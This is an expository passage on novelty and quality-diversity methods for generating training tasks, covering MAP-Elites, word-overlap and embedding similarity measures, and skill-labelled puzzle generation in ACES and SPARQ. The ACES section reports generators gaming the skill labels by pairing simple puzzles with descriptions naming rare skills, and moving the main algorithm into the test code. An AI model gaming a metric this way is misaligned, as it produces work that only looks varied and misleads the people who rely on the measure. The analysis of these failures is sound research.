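Suppose one candidate has a fitness of 0.2 and a novelty of 0.9, while another has 0.8 and 0.5. With a novelty weight of $w = 0.75$, the first scores 0.725 and the second 0.575, so the more novel candidate wins. With $w = 0.5$, they score 0.55 and 0.65, and the fitter one wins.

In the charging task, Gomes and colleagues used $w = 0.75$ after also trying 0.25 and 0.5. With the longer description, both the weighted sum and the rising threshold reached significantly higher fitness than novelty alone. The weighted sum found the same broad range of behaviours as novelty alone but tried fewer candidates in which few or no robots survived. The same weight helped little in the mazes.

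The maze experiments also tested a multi-objective search, which needs no weight because it keeps the two scores separate. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Gomes and colleagues found that it solved about as many mazes as the equally weighted sum and explored them more evenly.

In task generation, the weighted sum corresponds to adding a novelty term to the difficulty reward. A high value of one term can then make up for a low value of the other. With equal weights, an impossible task with a difficulty reward of 0 and a novelty of 1 scores 0.5, as does a copy of an old task with the highest possible difficulty reward and no novelty. A designer can avoid rewarding impossible tasks by giving a score of zero to any task that fails the minimal criterion. The copy's score depends on the weights, and a proposer may still produce copies if they are easier to write than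 new tasks.

### Local competition

The weighted sum makes all candidates compete on one fitness scale, however different they are. As Mouret and Clune (2015) recount in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Lehman and Stanley compared this in 2011 to judging butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers by one standard, such as speed, which doesn't help to find the fastest butterfly.

Their alternative, novelty search with local competition, scores each candidate on its sparseness, as in ordinary novelty search, and on its performance relative to its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. A fast butterfly can therefore score well on performance even though every bear is faster. A multi-objective search then selects on both scores. This was an early example of quality-diversity, a family of methods that seek the best candidate in each of many different niches.

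For tasks, local competition would compare a new geometry question with the geometry questions most like it. An unusually good one could then survive even if the difficulty of every programming puzzle suited the solver better. But Mouret and Clune note that candidates still compete on these relative scores across the whole population. A candidate that narrowly beats its neighbours gets less attention than one elsewhere that beats its own neighbours by a wide margin. Neighbourhoods also change during the search, which makes it hard to predict where the search will concentrate.

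### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, replaces these shifting neighbourhoods with a fixed grid. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features that distinguish candidates, then divides each feature into ranges. For robots, the performance measure might be speed, and the features height and weight. Each combination of ranges, such as tall and light, is one cell of the grid and forms a niche. The algorithm works as follows:

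1. Create some random candidates, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep only the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
3. Test the copy to measure its performance and find its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, put the copy there. If it is occupied, keep whichever candidate performs better.
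5. Return to step 2 and continue until the time or computing budget runs out.

MAP-Elites doesn't compute a novelty score. A new kind of candidate survives however badly it performs, because its cell is empty. A trivial variant falls into an occupied cell and survives only if it performs better than the occupant. This makes the algorithm stricter than the sparseness score, which can still give a repeat a substantial reward. In the open maze, a designer could assign all the space outside the maze to a single cell, so the robots that drove off would compete for one place.

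In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to report whether patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina. The grid divided connection cost and modularity, the extent to which a network splits into separate parts, into 512 ranges each. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, local competition or random sampling, and filled them with better networks. It also found the best single network, even though that was all the ordinary algorithm searched for. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary. They could not explain why local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling, so its settings may have put it at a disadvantage.

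They also traced the ancestry of some of the networks. Most had parents from the same part of the grid, but over many generations their lineages often passed through distant cells. Keeping a mediocre candidate in one niche can therefore help the search reach a good one in another.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Ten ranges for each of six features make a million cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes versions of MAP-Elites that let the designer set the number of cells directly. These use a Voronoi division, in which each cell contains the points closest to one of a chosen set of centres. Vassiliades and Mouret also note that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, which is a serious drawback for tasks if every evaluation requires several attempts by a solver.

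### Niches for tasks

For a task generator, a niche is a kind of task. ACES, a generator of programming puzzles, defines its niches by combinations of programming skills. *SPARQ*, by Havrilla and colleagues, does the same for mathematics. A language model labels each problem with up to three skills from a list of 100, such as algebra and polynomial factoring. This allows 166,750 combinations, though many may never occur in a sensible problem. The quality of a problem is one minus its solve rate if it passes the criterion, and zero otherwise. Each niche keeps a limited number of its highest-quality problems. The system picks a niche at random, takes a problem from it and prompts the generator for a variation.

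The baseline for this method was plain generation, which always modified one of the 7,500 original problems. After 100,000 problems, the method with niches had found about 5,000 combinations of skills, and plain generation about 4,250. The difference was larger among problems that passed the solve-rate criterion, where the method with niches found about 3,000 combinations and plain generation about 2,000. The niches broadened the collection only to the extent that the labels are reliable, because a trivial variant can still enter an empty niche if the labelling model assigns it a different set of skills.

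The broader collection did not produce a better solver. The smaller model solved 38% of a standard set of mathematics test questions before training, 44% after training on the problems from the niche method, and 47% after training on those from plain generation. Plain generation also gave better results on a separate set of competition questions.

Havrilla and colleagues suspect that invalid problems were part of the cause. Suppose a problem comes with a wrong answer, and the smaller model gives that same answer in 2 of its 16 attempts. The solve rate is 0.125, so the problem passes the criterion with a quality of 0.875. A sound problem that the model solves half the time has a quality of 0.5, so the faulty one replaces it if the niche is full. The generator then writes variations of the faulty problem, which are likely to be faulty too. Plain generation also produced invalid problems, but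 it never used them as starting points for new ones.

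## Measuring difference between texts by shared words and by embeddings

*SPARQ* could tell two problems apart only after a language model had labelled them with the skills they require. Many generators save effort by comparing the texts directly, either by counting shared words or by measuring the distance between embeddings. The designer then needs no list of skills, but the comparison may pick up differences unrelated to the work a task requires.

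### Three questions to compare

Three short mathematics questions make the risk concrete:

- A: "A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?"
- B: "A garage holds motorcycles and cars: 35 vehicles, 94 wheels. Count the cars."
- C: "A farm has chickens and rabbits with 94 legs. How many numbers of rabbits are possible?"

With $c$ chickens and $r$ rabbits, question A gives two equations:

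$$c + r = 35, \qquad 2c + 4r = 94$$

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves $2r = 24$, so there are 12 rabbits. Question B is a trivial variant of A. It gives the same equations, with motorcycles in place of chickens and cars in place of rabbits, so its answer is also 12.

Question C leaves out the number of heads, so only the equation for legs remains, which simplifies to $c + 2r = 47$. Many pairs of whole numbers satisfy it, and the question asks how many values $r$ can take. If the farm has at least one of each animal, $r$ can be anything from 1 to 23, so the answer is 23. A solver that has learned only the procedure for A cannot answer C. A useful measure would therefore place B close to A, and C further away.

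### Counting shared words

The simplest measure treats each text as a set of words, or of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

If we ignore capitals and punctuation and count numbers as words, A has 15 different words and B has 12. They share only "a", "and", "35" and "94", so their similarity is 4/23, or 0.17. C also has 15 different words and shares 12 of them with A, for a similarity of 12/18, or 0.67.

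Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical. BLEU, a score that researchers developed for comparing machine translations with human ones, takes some account of order. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the new text's n-grams that also occur in the old text, where each one counts at most as often as it occurs there. The usual version combines runs of one to four words:

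$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - \ell_{\text{old}}/\ell_{\text{new}}}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor in front, where $\ell$ is the length in words, lowers the score of a new text that is shorter than the old one. Question C shares 13 of its 16 single words with A, 10 of its 15 pairs, 7 of its 14 triples and 5 of its 13 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.53. Question B shares 4 of its 13 single words with A but no pairs, so it scores 0.

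ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

With repeated words counted, A has 17 words, B has 13 and C has 16. The longest common subsequence has 4 words for A and B, and 13 for A and C.

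| Comparison | Same equations | Jaccard | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 0.17 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A and C | no | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

All three measures rank the questions in the wrong order, so no threshold can accept C and reject B.

Self-Instruct (2022) started with a pool of 175 seed tasks and had GPT-3 write new instructions, accepting one only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7. With A in the pool, this filter would accept B and reject C. It works better on the crudest trivial variants. If a generator changed A to 40 heads and 110 legs, 15 of the 17 words would stay in place, and the filter would reject the copy because its similarity to A would be 0.88. Measuring word overlap takes little compute and catches variants that change only the numbers, but it misses those that also change the nouns and rephrase the question.

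The measures have a related weakness in their original use. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that common scores for summaries reward reuse of the reference's wording at the expense of its meaning.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings can catch rewordings that word overlap misses. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A new text usually has to be compared with many earlier ones, so the designer also has to turn those distances into one novelty score.

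Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested several ways of doing this. Write $v$ for the embedding of the new text and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for those of the earlier ones. The nearest-neighbour distance uses only the most similar earlier text:

$$D_{\text{nearest}} = 1 - \max_{j} \cos(v, v_j)$$

The mean distance averages over all of them:

$$D_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - \cos(v, v_j)\bigr)$$

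The centroid distance first averages the earlier embeddings into a single point and then measures the distance to it:

$$D_{\text{centroid}} = 1 - \cos(v, \bar v), \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

Nearest-neighbour, mean and centroid distances can rank tasks differently, even when one task is an exact copy. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the archive holds one task at $(1, 0)$ and another at $(0, 1)$. Under cosine distance, a copy of the task at $(1, 0)$ has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0. Its mean distance is 0.5, because it is far from the other task, and its centroid distance is 0.29. A task at $(1, 1)$, halfway between the two, might combine them in a new way. Its nearest-neighbour and mean distances are both 0.29, and its centroid distance is 0. Only the nearest-neighbour distance ranks this task above the copy.

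The mean and centroid distances agree here because they rank candidates in the same order when the archive is fixed and every embedding has length 1. If $v$ is a candidate's embedding and $\bar v$ is the mean of the archive's embeddings, the mean distance is $1 - v \cdot \bar v$ and the centroid distance is $1 - v \cdot \bar v / \lVert \bar v \rVert$. The rankings can differ only if the archive changes between candidates.

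The sparseness score from novelty search lies between these options, equalling the nearest-neighbour distance when $k = 1$ and the mean distance when $k = n$. The $k = n$ version did worst in Gomes and colleagues' mazes.

A different approach measures how much a new text enlarges the region that the embeddings cover. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, did this for science-fiction stories by language models, using 1,003 classic novels as the earlier texts. They computed the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings, which records how widely they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. Its determinant is proportional to the squared volume of an ellipsoid that describes the spread of the embeddings. The gain in volume is

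$$\Delta_{\text{vol}} = \log\det \Sigma_{\text{old} \,\cup\, \text{new}} - \log\det \Sigma_{\text{old}}$$

This score is higher for texts at the edge of the existing set. If four earlier tasks are points on a plane at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, adding a task at $(2,0)$ raises the log-determinant by about 0.51. Adding an exact copy of $(1,0)$ lowers it by 0.11, and adding a task in the empty centre lowers it by 0.45. The copy therefore scores higher than an original task that fills a gap. Volume gain is useful for moving a generator away from familiar tasks, but it is a poor detector of duplicates.

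Li, Song and colleagues reported volume gain together with nearest-neighbour novelty. Both rose when several copies of a small model criticised one another's drafts and then separately revised their own. Nearest-neighbour novelty went from 0.345 for a single writer to 0.441, and volume gain from 0.0138 to 0.0211.

### New relative to what

Designers have compared new texts with sets of very different sizes.

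The smallest set to compare a new task against is its seed, the example in the prompt that the generator is modifying. This comparison takes one calculation and catches simple rewording. But a generator could turn the same seed into the same variation a hundred times, and the comparison would miss the repetition because every copy would be equally far from the seed. Comparing the new task with the rest of its batch catches only the copies in that batch.

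In *ATLAS*, Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) keep an archive across all rounds of a system in which a language model writes complete algorithms for problems such as planning delivery routes. They embed each algorithm's name, description and code as one text. They discard one member of any pair that is closer than a strict threshold, or closer than a looser threshold if the two also perform about equally well. If the archive is still too large, they repeatedly discard the worse performer of the most similar pair, while protecting the algorithms closest to the current best.

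Yazdani and colleagues call this archive "semantic", but they specify that the word refers to similarity between embeddings, not to how the programs behave when run. Two programs that carry out the same procedure could both stay in the archive if their descriptions and code look different enough.

Bhushan and colleagues studied language models that build machine-learning systems for ten past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. They measured how much each solution differed from the model's own earlier attempts and, separately, from public solutions by people, which numbered 877 to 3,747 per competition. For GPT-5, novelty relative to its own attempts fell during a run, while novelty relative to the human solutions rose. Both can happen at once because a model can keep refining an approach that no person had tried.

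They treat novelty relative to people as a special case of novelty relative to oneself, because an idea that is new in history must also be new to its inventor. Their scores can break this rule, since a second version of an unprecedented solution is still unlike anything in the human collection but is no longer new to the model. A task generator judged only against outside texts could exploit this by finding one unusual task and repeating it.

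### Novelty relative to a training corpus

The largest set that researchers have used is a model's entire pretraining corpus, the text from which it first learned to predict words. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output $y$ as its smallest cosine distance to any document $d$ in the corpus $\mathcal{C}$, where $\phi$ is the function that produces embeddings:

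$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

This is the nearest-neighbour distance again, with a very large archive. They applied it to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining corpora are public. They approximated the formula in two steps. A quick search over embeddings picked the 100 closest passages for each output. A slower model, which compares texts token by token, then found the best match for pieces of the output 50 to 500 tokens long. Embedding the two corpora took about 8,000 hours on an H100, an AI processor, and the embeddings fill about 20 terabytes.

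The raw similarities were hard to interpret. Davydov and colleagues checked human texts that were certainly absent from the corpora and found that their similarity to the corpora still varied systematically, in part with length and subject. They therefore divided each score by the median score of comparable human text:

$$\text{calibrated similarity} = \frac{\text{similarity of the model's text}}{\text{median similarity of human text}}$$

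A value of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as new human writing. Higher values mean less novelty. If the human median were 0.60 and a model's passage scored 0.72, the calibrated similarity would be 1.2.

When the models continued a human document from its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both wrote text closer to their corpora when given no context, especially in short passages. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to the small number of ways to write a correct solution. A generator of mathematics tasks might score low for the same reason, even if it copied nothing.

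Two further findings are harder to interpret. The smaller SmolLM2 models wrote more novel text than the larger ones, which fits earlier evidence that larger models memorise more. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of good responses, also wrote more novel text than the original models. Davydov and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning teaches models to compose answers in new ways.

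The choice of corpus may explain part of the effect. The comparison covers only pretraining text, so a response that a model learned during instruction tuning can count as new. When asked how many people are in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 replied that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences to share. That answer had a calibrated similarity of 0.52, which makes it considerably more novel than human writing by this measure, although most chatbot users would recognise it as a stock phrase. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour learned during instruction tuning can make responses score as more novel.

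The results also depend somewhat on the human text used for calibration. Using a different set of correct answers for TruthfulQA swapped the ranks of the two tuned SmolLM2 models, but tuned models remained more novel than untuned ones.

### Agreement with human judgement

Bhushan and colleagues ran the best available test of the different distance measures. They divided the models' work into episodes, each running from a new plan to a program that produced a valid result. Three annotators experienced in machine learning rated 300 episodes on how much the approach differed from earlier ones in the same run, from 0 for adjusting a setting to 4 for reframing the whole problem. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.724 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

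Bhushan and colleagues then embedded the plan and code of each episode and compared the ratings with four distances. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the episodes in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Distance from earlier episodes | Correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.637 | 0.565 to 0.700 |
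| Centroid | 0.589 | 0.510 to 0.659 |
| Mean | 0.503 | 0.413 to 0.583 |
| Graph | −0.329 | −0.426 to −0.224 |

The graph measure links episodes whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.4 and scores a new episode by how much must be added to the graph to include it and its links. An episode that resembles many others needs more links, so it scores higher even though it is less novel. Reversing the sign would give a correlation of 0.329, still the weakest of the four.

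The order of the other three matches the small example with the copied task, where only the nearest-neighbour distance detected the copy. Its lead over the centroid distance is modest, and the confidence intervals overlap. Some of its success may also come from the order of the episodes. Later attempts have more earlier ones to resemble, so the nearest-neighbour distance tends to shrink during a run. GPT-5's ratings of the models' novelty also fell over a run. Bhushan and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge after finding that its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.732. A measure that only counted earlier episodes might therefore have shown some correlation.

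Even at face value, a correlation of 0.637 allows for many individual errors. That may be acceptable for tracking the variety of a large collection, but less so for a filter that accepts or rejects each task, or for a reward that a proposer is trained to maximise. The experiment also concerned solutions to machine-learning problems, and the correlation could differ for short mathematics questions.

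In a smaller check by Davydov and colleagues, one person read 149 pairs of answers, one from the original SmolLM2 and one from the tuned version, and chose the more novel or creative answer without knowing which model had written it. The choice agreed with the corpus-based score in 83% of pairs. This is encouraging, but every pair compared the same two models, which the score had already separated clearly, so the labeller could have reached high agreement by preferring the tuned model's style.

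### Texts that share words but not meaning

Embedding similarity still depends partly on shared words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) give clear examples in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained models to report topics that earlier training had hidden in them. They had a language model rate each guess's similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5, and they also computed a cosine similarity with an embedding model and rescaled it to the same range.

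| Guess | True topic | Language model's rating | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |

Pythia was the title of the priestess who served as oracle at Delphi, so the guess is right, although it shares no word with the true topic. The guess "Halo" scored high largely because it shares a word with "halo effect", a bias in judgement. Goel and colleagues conclude that the embeddings tended to give higher scores to shared words, while the language model was better at recognising the same concept in different words.

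These are the largest disagreements in the data, so they do not show how common such errors are. On average, the two scores ranked the methods in the experiment alike. The scores were also checked against a language model rather than a person, and the texts were only a few words long, which gives an embedding model little context.

Rizwan and colleagues tested for this problem more systematically with sets of three sentences. Each set had an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that kept most of the original's words but changed its meaning. An embedding passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

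Two recent embedding models almost always passed when the distractor mainly replaced one named thing with another. They did much worse on a harder collection, in which some distractors changed a detail such as colour or size, or a relation such as who does what to whom. Within that collection, they did best when the main object changed.

This pattern is awkward for a task generator because question B replaces every object in question A but keeps the relations between the numbers, while C keeps the objects and removes one of those relations. An embedding model that is more sensitive to objects than to relations could also place B farther from A than it places C, as the word counts do. The designer has to test whether a particular model does this, because the distance formulas alone don't determine it.

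Better embeddings would not entirely remove the difficulty. A question about a garage differs in meaning from one about a farm, so even a model that represented meaning perfectly could place A and B some distance apart, although they share the same calculation. One way to reveal the shared calculation is to turn each question into a short program before comparing them, as Li, He and colleagues do.

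### Style and shared subject matter

An embedding also reflects how a text is written, including its length, tone and format, so a proposer could earn novelty by turning the same question into a letter or a dialogue. In *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues, among them Lehman and Stanley, warn that embedding distances can confuse style with content. Davydov and colleagues describe embeddings as relatively insensitive to style, but only in comparison with counts of matching n-grams, which change with almost any rewording.

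D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained small models to be ignorant of one topic, such as dental hygiene, and asked them for ideas about it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed each idea. The researchers did not measure the distance between an idea and its developed version, because most of it would typically come from the change of model.

A shared style can also hide differences between texts. After Gemini rewrote all the ideas, those from the ignorant models and those from ordinary models were closer together in embedding space. For some topics the difference was no longer significant, although a language-model judge still rated the ignorant models' ideas as more novel. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that having Gemini write every final version reduced differences in style. Gemini's own knowledge of the topic probably also made the content more similar.

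One precaution is to put all texts into the same style before embedding them. Bhushan and colleagues had a language model summarise both human and machine-written code with the same prompt, so that the comparison would depend more on the method than on coding habits. However, a poor summary can leave out a real difference.

Shared subject matter causes a separate problem. If every text in a collection is about dental hygiene, all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, and the similarities crowd together near the top of the scale. D'Ambrosio and colleagues subtracted the topic's direction from each embedding before comparing them. If $t$ is an arrow of length 1 that points in the topic's direction, the part of $v$ that remains is

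$$v' = v - (v \cdot t)\, t$$

They then rescaled each remainder to length 1. Suppose the topic lies along $t = (1, 0)$ and two ideas have the embeddings $(7, 1)$ and $(7, -1)$. Their cosine similarity is $(49 - 1)/50 = 0.96$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.85 would treat them as near-duplicates. Subtracting each embedding's component along $t$ leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

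Subtraction can thus reveal differences within a narrow topic, but it also magnifies any other differences that remain. If the two ideas differed only in tone, the same calculation would make them look like opposites. The designer also has to set a new threshold, because one chosen for ordinary embeddings no longer applies.

### Why nonsense can score as novel

A distance measures how far a text is from earlier ones, not whether it makes sense. The question "How many Tuesdays weigh purple divided by a garage?" has 9 different words and shares "how", "many" and "a" with question A, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/21, or 0.14. The measure therefore ranks it as more novel than B. Embedding distances can produce the same error.

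Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot easily separate new combinations of ideas from noise. To see how much this mattered, they read 50 texts from each of four SmolLM2 models, all written without context, and removed those that seemed incoherent. They removed 8, 6 and 7 texts from three of the models and none from the fourth. The scores shifted slightly, but the overall trends remained. However, these models had not been trained to score well on novelty. Rewarding a proposer for distance encourages it to produce more incoherent texts, so an effect that is small in ordinary writing may grow during training.

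The same caution applies to volume gain. Li, Song and colleagues note that higher values on their measures may reflect randomness instead of better writing, and they interpret these values alongside quality ratings.

Coherent text can also score highly just because it is off the subject. As a check, Bhushan and colleagues scored working solutions to one competition as if they were attempts at another, for example by comparing a program for classifying images with human solutions to a problem about text. These misplaced solutions averaged 2.39 on the scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's real attempts and 0.74 for solutions by human gold medallists.

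The usual protection is a minimal criterion. Davydov and colleagues applied one in their tests on mathematics and TruthfulQA by keeping only correct answers. This protection depends on how well the check identifies correct answers. For a TruthfulQA question about what happens if you swallow gum, the reference answer is that it passes through the digestive system. The original SmolLM2's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, had a calibrated similarity of 4.88, far closer to the corpus than human text is. The tuned model's answer, that gum can block the digestive system, scored 0.51. The check accepted both answers as correct, though the more novel one fits the reference answer less well.

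## Searching for tasks that combine skills in new ways

A designer can compare tasks by the skills needed to solve them and ignore their wording. The question about chickens and rabbits and the one about motorcycles and cars both require simultaneous equations, so they get the same skill label. The question of how many different numbers of rabbits are possible requires counting whole-number solutions, so it gets a different label. If the labels are right, they rank these questions correctly, which word overlap does not.

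### Puzzles labelled by skill

*ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023; substantially revised 2024) introduced a Python puzzle generator built around such labels. Each puzzle is a short program that tests an answer, and solving it means finding an answer that passes. One puzzle asks for a string with 1,000 o's, no two adjacent, and repeating "ho" 1,000 times solves it. A language model choosing from the original list of ten skills labelled this puzzle "counting and combinatorics" and "string manipulation". A version with 2,000 a's would presumably get the same labels and count as the same kind of task.

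The 2024 list has 20 skills, among them graph theory, number theory, hashing and recursion (solving a problem by reducing it to smaller copies of itself). The labelling model gives each puzzle between one and five of them. The exact combination is the behaviour characterisation, and each combination forms a niche, as in MAP-Elites. The number of niches is

$$\binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{2} + \binom{20}{3} + \binom{20}{4} + \binom{20}{5} = 21{,}699$$

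About 71% of these niches combine five skills.

The generator starts with an archive of existing puzzles and repeats the following loop:

1. Pick a target combination of skills.
2. Take three puzzles from nearby niches and show them to a language model, along with their skills and difficulty scores.
3. Ask the model for new puzzles that require exactly the target skills and are harder than the examples.
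4. Let a solver attempt each new puzzle 50 times, and discard the puzzle if every attempt fails.
5. Have a model describe each remaining puzzle and label its skills.
6. Store the puzzle in the niche that matches its labels.

Two niches are near each other if their lists of skills differ by only a few skills. Suppose the target niche combines recursion, hashing and string manipulation. A puzzle labelled with hashing and string manipulation differs from it by one skill, while one labelled with graph theory and string manipulation differs by three, since it lacks recursion and hashing and adds graph theory.

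The target only guides the request, so a puzzle that misses it still goes into the niche that its labels indicate. Pourcel and colleagues care more about reaching new niches than about hitting the target. This method improves on plain mutation because the system can prompt the model for a combination that the archive lacks, whereas MAP-Elites changes an existing candidate without choosing its niche in advance.

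Requiring at least one success in 50 attempts serves as a minimal criterion. It removes impossible puzzles, but also some very hard ones. If the solver gets a puzzle right 1% of the time, it has about a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). At a solve rate of 5%, the chance drops to about 8%.

### What the runs produced

Each run made 6,400 generation attempts, and Pourcel and colleagues repeated every method with three random seeds. The best results filled about 700 niches, or 3% of the total. A run would have filled less than 30% even if every attempt had filled a new niche, and many combinations may have no sensible puzzle.

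The puzzles were hard for the models of the time. Solvers averaged 60% on HumanEval+, an established set of programming problems, and 19% on puzzles from ACES-ELM, a variant in which the model modifies one particular example towards the target skills. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to how current models would do on the same puzzles.

The more lasting result is about how to describe the puzzles. The 2023 version compared the full method with three simpler ones. Static generation always showed the model three random puzzles from a fixed collection. A second method mutated stored puzzles and sorted them by skill, but set no targets. A third also mutated stored puzzles, but sorted them by embedding, dividing the embedding space into 1,024 cells to match the $2^{10}$ combinations of the ten skills then in use.

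Pourcel and colleagues measured the variety of each collection in three embedding spaces, one of which the third method had used for its cells. The skill-based search had used none of them. The third method did fairly well in its own space and worse in the other two. Sorting by skill gave the most varied collection in every space. The version with targets came first in two spaces, and the version without targets came first in the other.

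This is good evidence that skill labels capture something more general than the quirks of one embedding model. A search can spread out in a single embedding space through features specific to that model, and its results may hardly differ in another model's space. However, two of the three embedding models were different sizes of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. The skill-based search with targets also produced longer puzzles than static generation, and length may have contributed to the measured variety.

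### How accurate the labels are

To check the labels, Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 generated puzzles by hand and compared the results with the model's. The agreement came to an F1 score of 0.73. This score combines precision $P$, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct labels that the model assigns:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If 100 labels truly apply, and the model assigns 100, of which 73 are correct, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.73. In the 2023 version, the model was particularly poor at detecting skills such as geometry and the use of stacks and queues. Pourcel and colleagues point out that people also find this labelling hard, and argue that a search can produce variety without perfect labels.

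Labeling errors affect counts of filled niches more than they affect the search. One wrong label moves a puzzle to another niche. If a puzzle needs three skills and the model detects each with a probability of 0.73, independently of the others, it finds all three only 39% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but many puzzles must still be in the wrong niche.

Labelling errors also matter more for rare skills. Suppose 20 puzzles in 1,000 involve probability, and the model detects them all but wrongly adds the label to 2% of the other 980. There are then 20 correct labels and about 20 false ones, so about half the puzzles in the niches for probability do not belong there. An archive that reserves space for rare combinations will therefore collect a disproportionate share of the model's mistakes.

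### Simple puzzles with impressive descriptions

In early trials, the generator produced many such mistakes. It wrote simple puzzles whose descriptions listed rare skills, and the labelling model copied the skills from the description instead of inferring them from the program. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, add that the archive in one such trial started with only three puzzles. Most niches filled up, so the system appeared to produce a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

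This pattern spread through the examples in the prompts, not through a reward, since ACES does not train its generator. Suppose a simple puzzle has a description that mentions graph theory and probability. The labelling model puts it in the niche for those two skills, which may otherwise be empty. Whenever the target is close to that niche, the prompt then includes this puzzle as an example. The generator imitates it by pairing another simple program with a description that names the new target skills. The labelling model puts the new puzzle in another empty niche, and it becomes an example too.

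Puzzles that really combine several skills spread more slowly. A program that combines graph theory, recursion and hashing is harder to write than a simple one, and the solver is more likely to fail all 50 attempts at it. The archive also started with only three puzzles, so there were few sound examples to dilute the bad ones.

Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by asking a model, in a separate request, to state in a sentence or two what the finished puzzle's solution must achieve. This request leaves out the target skills, so the model is much less likely to list skills the program doesn't need than when it writes the description while generating the puzzle, with the target skills in its prompt.

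The program itself can still mislead the labelling model. In an example printed with the prompts, a model has changed a puzzle about the beginnings of words into one about perfect squares and divisibility. The new program goes through the numbers 1 to 5, stops at the first perfect square, and tests whether the answer is divisible by it. The first perfect square is 1, so every whole number passes. A labeller could reasonably label this puzzle as number theory, although solving it requires none.

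This can happen because the labelling prompt specifies topics "actually used in the puzzle", which need not be the skills a solver needs. Pourcel and colleagues read puzzles from the 2023 version and noticed that generators often moved the main algorithm from the solution into the program that tests it, so the solver only had to supply suitable inputs. Such a puzzle may contain a complicated graph search that the solver never has to understand. An easy puzzle of this kind gets a low difficulty score but can still fill an empty niche.

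A stricter test would be to label the solver's successful solutions as well as the puzzle. If a puzzle is labeled as requiring recursion but most successful solutions don't use it, the label is probably wrong.

### Combinations that do not belong together

Even if skills were labelled accurately, some combinations would not be worth pursuing. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, warn that random combinations of skills can produce incoherent instructions, while combinations from one small area tend to be redundant. Their method first records which skills occur together in existing instructions and groups the skills into a tree, with closely related ones on neighbouring branches. To build a combination, it searches nearby branches for each next skill, then widens the search. Among the skills within reach,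 it chooses the one that adds the most information about the tree to what the already chosen skills provide.

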